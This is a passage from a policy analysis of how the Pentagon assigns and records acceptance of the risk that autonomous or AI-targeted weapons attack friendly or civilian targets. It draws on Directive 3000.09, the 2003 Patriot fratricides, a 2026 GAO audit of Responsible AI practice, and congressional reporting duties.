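- how often it mistakes a civilian or friendly vehicle for a target, with the upper bound as well as the estimate;
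- which objects it confuses with armour, such as excavators or a particular ally's troop carriers;
- whether a wrong attack is likely to repeat, in which case the unit should stop launching after the first one.

DoD Directive 3000.09 requires training and doctrine to help commanders understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions, and it requires the services to review both periodically. But an annual review of the training would leave a commander almost a year behind a classifier that changes every month, and the directive does not require anyone to send commanders its error rate. A one-page notice with each update would probably help commanders more than another course.

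The acquisition side already has some of the information. The U.S. Air Force (2023) provides for a database that shows its safety offices, and others as required, the status of risks that the CAE and PEOs have accepted for one acquisition centre's systems. If the commands that use the weapons had access, they could at least check the limits on each acceptance.

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It also raises the possibility that the speed of war will require "completely autonomous systems". Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool they use.

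The commander's responsibility therefore stays the same, while the commander's control over individual attacks may shrink. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, but the example munition gives no output to check between launch and impact. The commander can exercise judgment only beforehand, by choosing the area, time and number of munitions. The doctrine, at least as NDTV reports it, settles responsibility for the effects of an attack but does not address the separate matter of an informed decision to accept a known error rate. NSPM-11 is similarly general, calling for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", as quoted in AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

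One future commander might take part in both decisions. Vincent reports that the Autonomous Warfare Command is to bring the military's drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters and reach its first level of operational readiness by October 2027. The Pentagon wants it to have acquisition and "service-like" powers. If the command bought the example munition, represented its users and sent it into combat, the same officer could be in charge of the people who accept the risk, those who concur and those who launch, even though those accepting and concurring would still sign separately. To keep some independence, the Pentagon could have another command provide the user representative.

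### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September is the Pentagon's most detailed recent attempt to speed up approvals like these. It covers only counter-drone systems, so it would apply to the automatic gun defending a base but not to the example munition. It makes the services reuse earlier safety reviews and puts Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, in charge of a shared store of evidence. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that this store will hold technical data, common hazard assessments and approved mitigation measures.

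Such a store would help a second service find hazards that the first had already identified, but it could also pass on the first service's omissions. If the Navy never considered that the gun might fire at a medical helicopter, the Army would inherit a hazard assessment without that hazard and would have less reason to do its own assessment.

How much the services can reuse depends on what counts as the same system. According to the Department's press release, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the ban on repeat reviews applies only if the configuration is also the same. If the gun's classifier has new weights, its configuration has arguably changed, so the service could review it again. A program office in a hurry could answer that the gun is the same model and that retraining is routine.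 The memorandum's exception for material changes has the same weakness as "substantially differ" in the directive, because the result depends on who judges the change.

The rule on interim approvals is also hard to match with the safety standard, because it applies to "low or manageable risk" and MIL-STD-882E has no manageable level. A serious risk might be manageable if the base kept friendly aircraft away from the gun, but someone at the PEO level would still have to accept it. An interim approval could sensibly limit the gun to certain hours and expire after 90 days, which would give testers time to collect better data without exposing every flight to the risk.

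Treating delay as a risk corrects a bias, since an official who blocks a useful gun rarely gets the blame when a drone hits the base. But it may create the opposite bias. Every refusal goes to the task force, and under the corrected copy of 5 November, officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", as Vincent reports. An official who doubts the gun's classifier now has to explain the doubt to an organisation whose job is to get such weapons into use. The safety standard also requires a record when someone accepts a risk, so a fair process would compare the two records, weighing the estimated chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft against the estimated harm from drones that get through while the base waits.

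Every approval step must have a named owner, a deadline and a route for taking disputes higher. According to ExecutiveGov, a requester who gets no answer within 30 days must notify the secretary's front office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. These rules would have helped in the retraining case, where it is unclear who decides whether a change is substantial, by at least giving the commander a named owner to contact.

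However, the official who must answer an approval request on time is not necessarily responsible for exposing people to a known danger. An Army official could approve the gun on day 29, meet every requirement in the memorandum, and still leave open whether anyone had accepted the risk to aircraft using the neighboring airport.

The November correction did not address this. According to its footnote, the correction removed references to a deputy general counsel for the programmes of the unmanned systems portfolio manager. Completed legal reviews now go through the task force's own legal adviser. Vincent adds that the correction dropped a sentence describing the task force as part of the portfolio manager's organisation. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gives the manager oversight of the task force's missions and funding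 but does not move its staff, so the relationship between the two is still somewhat unclear.

The press release also states that the memorandum does not change the rules on operational use or authorise compromises to the safety of the public or service members, so Instruction 5000.88 presumably still determines who accepts the gun's hazards. The memorandum gives that official a deadline and evidence from another service. Whether these improve the decision will depend largely on how closely the other service's test conditions resemble those at the base where the gun will stand.

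## What accidents and audits show about who held the risk

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them from the ground. The 2003 version used no machine learning, and the accidents happened nine years before the first Directive 3000.09. But Patriot's software misclassified friendly aircraft, much as the example munition's classifier might mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier, and several inquiries investigated how that happened.

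### Two aircraft that Patriot took for missiles

On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. The computer's classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

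A second check, identification friend or foe (IFF), should have saved the aircraft. IFF equipment sends out a signal, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado's encrypted IFF did not reply, most likely because its power supply had failed without a warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, but the crew still decided to fire.

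The Patriot crew could have waited, and the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, according to the Ministry of Defence. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. The ministry estimates that they had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may count from different moments, but a human supervisor could have done much more in one minute than in ten seconds.

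The second accident happened on 2 April near Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the jet and also took it for a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), based on a summary by US Central Command, reports that the matching identifications made the operators more and more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The agreement was weaker evidence than three independent identifications would have been, because each new one reinforced the last and both batteries used the same kind of system.

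Central Command concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It decided that no disciplinary action was warranted in the F/A-18 case.

### What the Army knew beforehand

Hawley found that operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's automated engagement logic could misclassify aircraft and missiles. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and information about it was not included in operator training or procedures. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's known errors, but no test checked whether they could.

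People also knew that IFF was unreliable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the secretary of defense, wrote that the encrypted mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, and that the board was still puzzled why the problem never got enough support for a robust fix. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing on lessons from the war described electronic identification as having "low reliability".

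In system safety terms, misclassification was therefore a known hazard with a weak safeguard. Version D of MIL-STD-882, current in 2003, already included a step for accepting the remaining risk. Yet the public findings on the two accidents do not name any official who had accepted the risk that Patriot would shoot down a friendly aircraft.

An official may still have signed to accept the risk. The Army board's reports and the full Defense Science Board study are classified, and the British summary is six pages long. Accident investigators also look mainly for causes, and may have had no reason to search the programme's files for a signature. Even if an official did sign, the crews seem not to have benefited. The risk had in effect passed to them, though they had neither agreed to it nor been trained to manage it.

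The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists changes made after the war, including satellite radio links to higher headquarters and better software for classifying airborne objects. But when the Army tested a later software build that was supposed to fix many of the problems, simulated friendly fire was still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley.

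After the test, the Army prepared a request for a conditional release of the new build, which would allow it to issue the equipment to units before it was fully ready. This request is more relevant to risk acceptance than the accidents themselves. Hawley reports that it mostly ignored the operator and training problems revealed by the test, although an Army board had found that similar problems contributed to the 2003 deaths. An official who relied on the request would have learned little about the danger to friendly pilots.

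### How today's rules would treat Patriot

Real numbers from the 2003 war show how the choice of exposure unit can change a risk rating, a problem that also affects the example munition. American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot radars might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times; the last row below assumes four million.

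| Unit of exposure | Rate of fatal wrong engagements | Level under MIL-STD-882E's example bounds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Patriot engagement | 2 in 11, or about 18% | Frequent | High |
| One coalition sortie | About 1 in 20,500 | Remote | Serious |
| One observation of a friendly aircraft | 1 in 2 million | Improbable | Medium |

The component acquisition executive (CAE), an official at the program executive officer (PEO) level or the program manager would accept the risk, depending on the row. Engagements are probably the easiest unit to defend, because the standard's appendix mentions missile firings. The sample of eleven is small, but even the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, about 2%, would make the risk high. The per-sortie figure is still useful because it is closer to the danger a pilot faced on one flight.

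The table also shows why a fairly accurate classifier can do badly when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged. If the system had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have made about four such errors while engaging nine real missiles. The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's largely automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war. A risk acceptance based on heavy missile attacks would therefore have been a poor guide to the risk in this war.

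An engineer rating Patriot's software on paper might also have overestimated its safeguards. Under the advisory appendix to the current standard, the risk is medium if two independent barriers stand between a software defect and a catastrophic mishap. Patriot seemed to have two, the IFF check and the human crew. But on the night of the Tornado accident, the IFF check had failed, and the crew had learned to trust the computer.

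Patriot would probably not need the senior review today. If a crew member selects each target, it is a semi-autonomous weapon. If it fires by itself while an operator watches, it probably falls under the exemption for supervised weapons that defend occupied bases against sudden attacks. The argument for that exemption depends on the operator having time to stop a bad engagement, so it would be much stronger if the operator had a minute to decide rather than ten seconds.

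Replacing Patriot's programmed criteria with a learned classifier would not necessarily change this answer either, because the directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by how the software was built. For this kind of weapon, the CAE's decision to accept a high risk may be the only senior decision about wrong engagements. It is therefore more troubling that the Patriot findings don't identify who accepted the risk than it would be if the three senior reviewers also had to review the weapon.

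### The October 2026 audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how the Pentagon applies its own AI principles, on 14 October 2026. The study followed a request in a Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets for what the Pentagon calls "Responsible AI", and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of effort.

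GAO surveyed ten parts of the Department about one AI project each. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The projects included automatic target recognition and tools for surveillance and decision-making, so the results are not specifically about weapons. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from June to August 2025.

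Three of the answers bear on engagement risk:

- Six respondents said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said they had not.
- Four said that no requirements for their project were aligned with the Responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The other seven expected monitoring.

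A team that has identified no risks may not have looked as hard as one that has found some, and it has nothing to put in a hazard log. If one of the four projects were a target classifier, a report of no identified risks would be much more worrying than a list of known errors.

The second answer is weaker evidence of a problem than it sounds. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, and that some of the projects were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

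The answers on monitoring matter more for a fielded weapon, because without monitoring, the official who accepted a classifier's risk might never learn that its error rate had risen. The senior reviewers are supposed to verify before fielding that a monitoring regime exists.

Ten projects are too few to show how common any of this is. GAO did not pick them at random and cautioned against generalising from them. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real total was probably higher. The survey predates the January 2026 strategy requiring the Department to speed up its use of AI, so current practice could be better or worse.

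The study also leaves open who accepted the risks. GAO's main findings and the press coverage are about identifying risks, following tenets and monitoring, and do not mention signed risk acceptances. They therefore do not show how many of the six teams that had identified risks, if any, took them to the right official.

According to Bot Mutiny, the Air Force told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A program manager can still measure how often such a model picks the wrong target. But without knowing what the company trained it on, the program would struggle to list the causes of those errors in a hazard log or predict which new environments would be dangerous.

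The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The department-wide council of Responsible AI staff did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed with both but had implemented neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports.

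The reorganisation could also affect the senior review. In August 2025 the Pentagon put its chief digital and AI officer, whose office contains the division, under the authority of the under secretary for research and engineering. The officer previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, according to GAO. The under secretary is one of the three officials who approve a weapon before formal development, and the AI officer has a representative in the working group that advises the senior reviewers. The AI office's advice therefore now comes from within a reviewer's own organisation, which might get it more attention but also makes it less independent.

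Before the audit, Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, had already complained at a May 2025 hearing that the Department often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times.

Secretary Hegseth has since said, in a January speech at SpaceX, that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports. Even if one could call this accepting a risk on behalf of the whole Department, it would not count under MIL-STD-882E. The statement does not refer to a particular hazard or configuration and has no rating, so it could not replace the CAE's signature in the example munition's log entry.

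### The public record of senior reviews

Even less is public about the three senior reviewers. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed their review. There appears to have been no public count since then of the reviews held, the weapons approved or refused, or the waivers granted by the Deputy Secretary.

The 2019 statement covers almost seven years and has more than one possible explanation. Perhaps nobody had tried to develop a weapon that needed approval. Programmes might also have classified their weapons as semi-autonomous or exempt, in some cases after changing the design to avoid the review. Since 2023, programmes have had to document decisions that a weapon is exempt, so the Pentagon should now have the records to tell these explanations apart, though the directive does not require it to publish them.

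The lack of public information also makes it hard to answer Human Rights Watch's objection to the urgent-need waiver, because outsiders cannot tell whether the waiver is reserved for rare emergencies or used routinely. A weapon could skip the senior review without anyone outside the government finding out until it was in use, and perhaps not even then.

The Department's public answers have been general. The Pentagon's statement to NOTUS about the operator and the chain of command may help determine who is responsible after an attack, but it doesn't explain how a weapon got approved. The directive is a better answer, because a waiver leaves the requirements for testing, legal review and system safety in place. But the results of those steps are usually not public either, so the public still has to trust the Department on the point in dispute.

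### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has dealt with part of this problem by requiring the Pentagon to report to its committees. The duties have built up over several annual defence authorisation acts:

| Act or bill | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 act | Changes to Directive 3000.09, with the reasons | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025 act | Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 |
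| Fiscal 2026 act | Waivers under the directive | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2027 bill, Senate version of June 2026 | Incidents involving autonomous weapons | Would apply only if it became law |

The fiscal 2026 act probably does the most to answer Human Rights Watch. Once the defence committees learned of a waiver for the example munition, they could ask for the test results or hold a closed hearing. The public might still hear nothing, because notifying a committee does not make the waiver public.

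None of these duties appears to require the Pentagon to report who accepted a weapon's engagement risk, or at what error rate. A committee that read that the Pentagon had approved the munition for fielding could reasonably assume that someone had also accepted the risk of wrong attacks. It would have to request the hazard log to find out whether the programme had even recorded that risk.

The incident reports in the Senate's bill would come closest to showing who accepted the risk, because the committee would naturally ask that next after a wrong attack. But they would come too late for the first victims. They might also miss a modern version of the Patriot accidents, because a law covering only weapons that select their own targets might exclude a battery whose crew approves each launch.

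### Why no hazard log is public

There appears to be no published risk acceptance or hazard log for any American weapon with a learned targeting function. Even if every such programme had logged wrong engagements and obtained the right signature, the public would probably see none of the paperwork, because a useful log lists the conditions in which a weapon fails, and an enemy could use that list to choose its decoys. The absence of public documents is therefore little evidence of whether programmes are following the rules.

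Because hazard logs are not public, outsiders cannot check the most important decision about engagement risk, which is whether a programme treats a wrong engagement as a mishap. A program manager on a new programme who wants to log misidentified civilian trucks also has to work out the wording, the unit of exposure and the accepting official without seeing how anyone else did it, unless colleagues with the right clearances can share their logs.

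The Pentagon could publish the number of senior reviews and waivers each year, and how many weapons with learned targeting have a signed risk acceptance for unintended engagements at each risk level. These counts would not help an enemy by revealing, for example, which paint pattern fools a classifier. If the Pentagon reported ten such weapons in the field and only six signed acceptances, Congress would know to ask about the other four.
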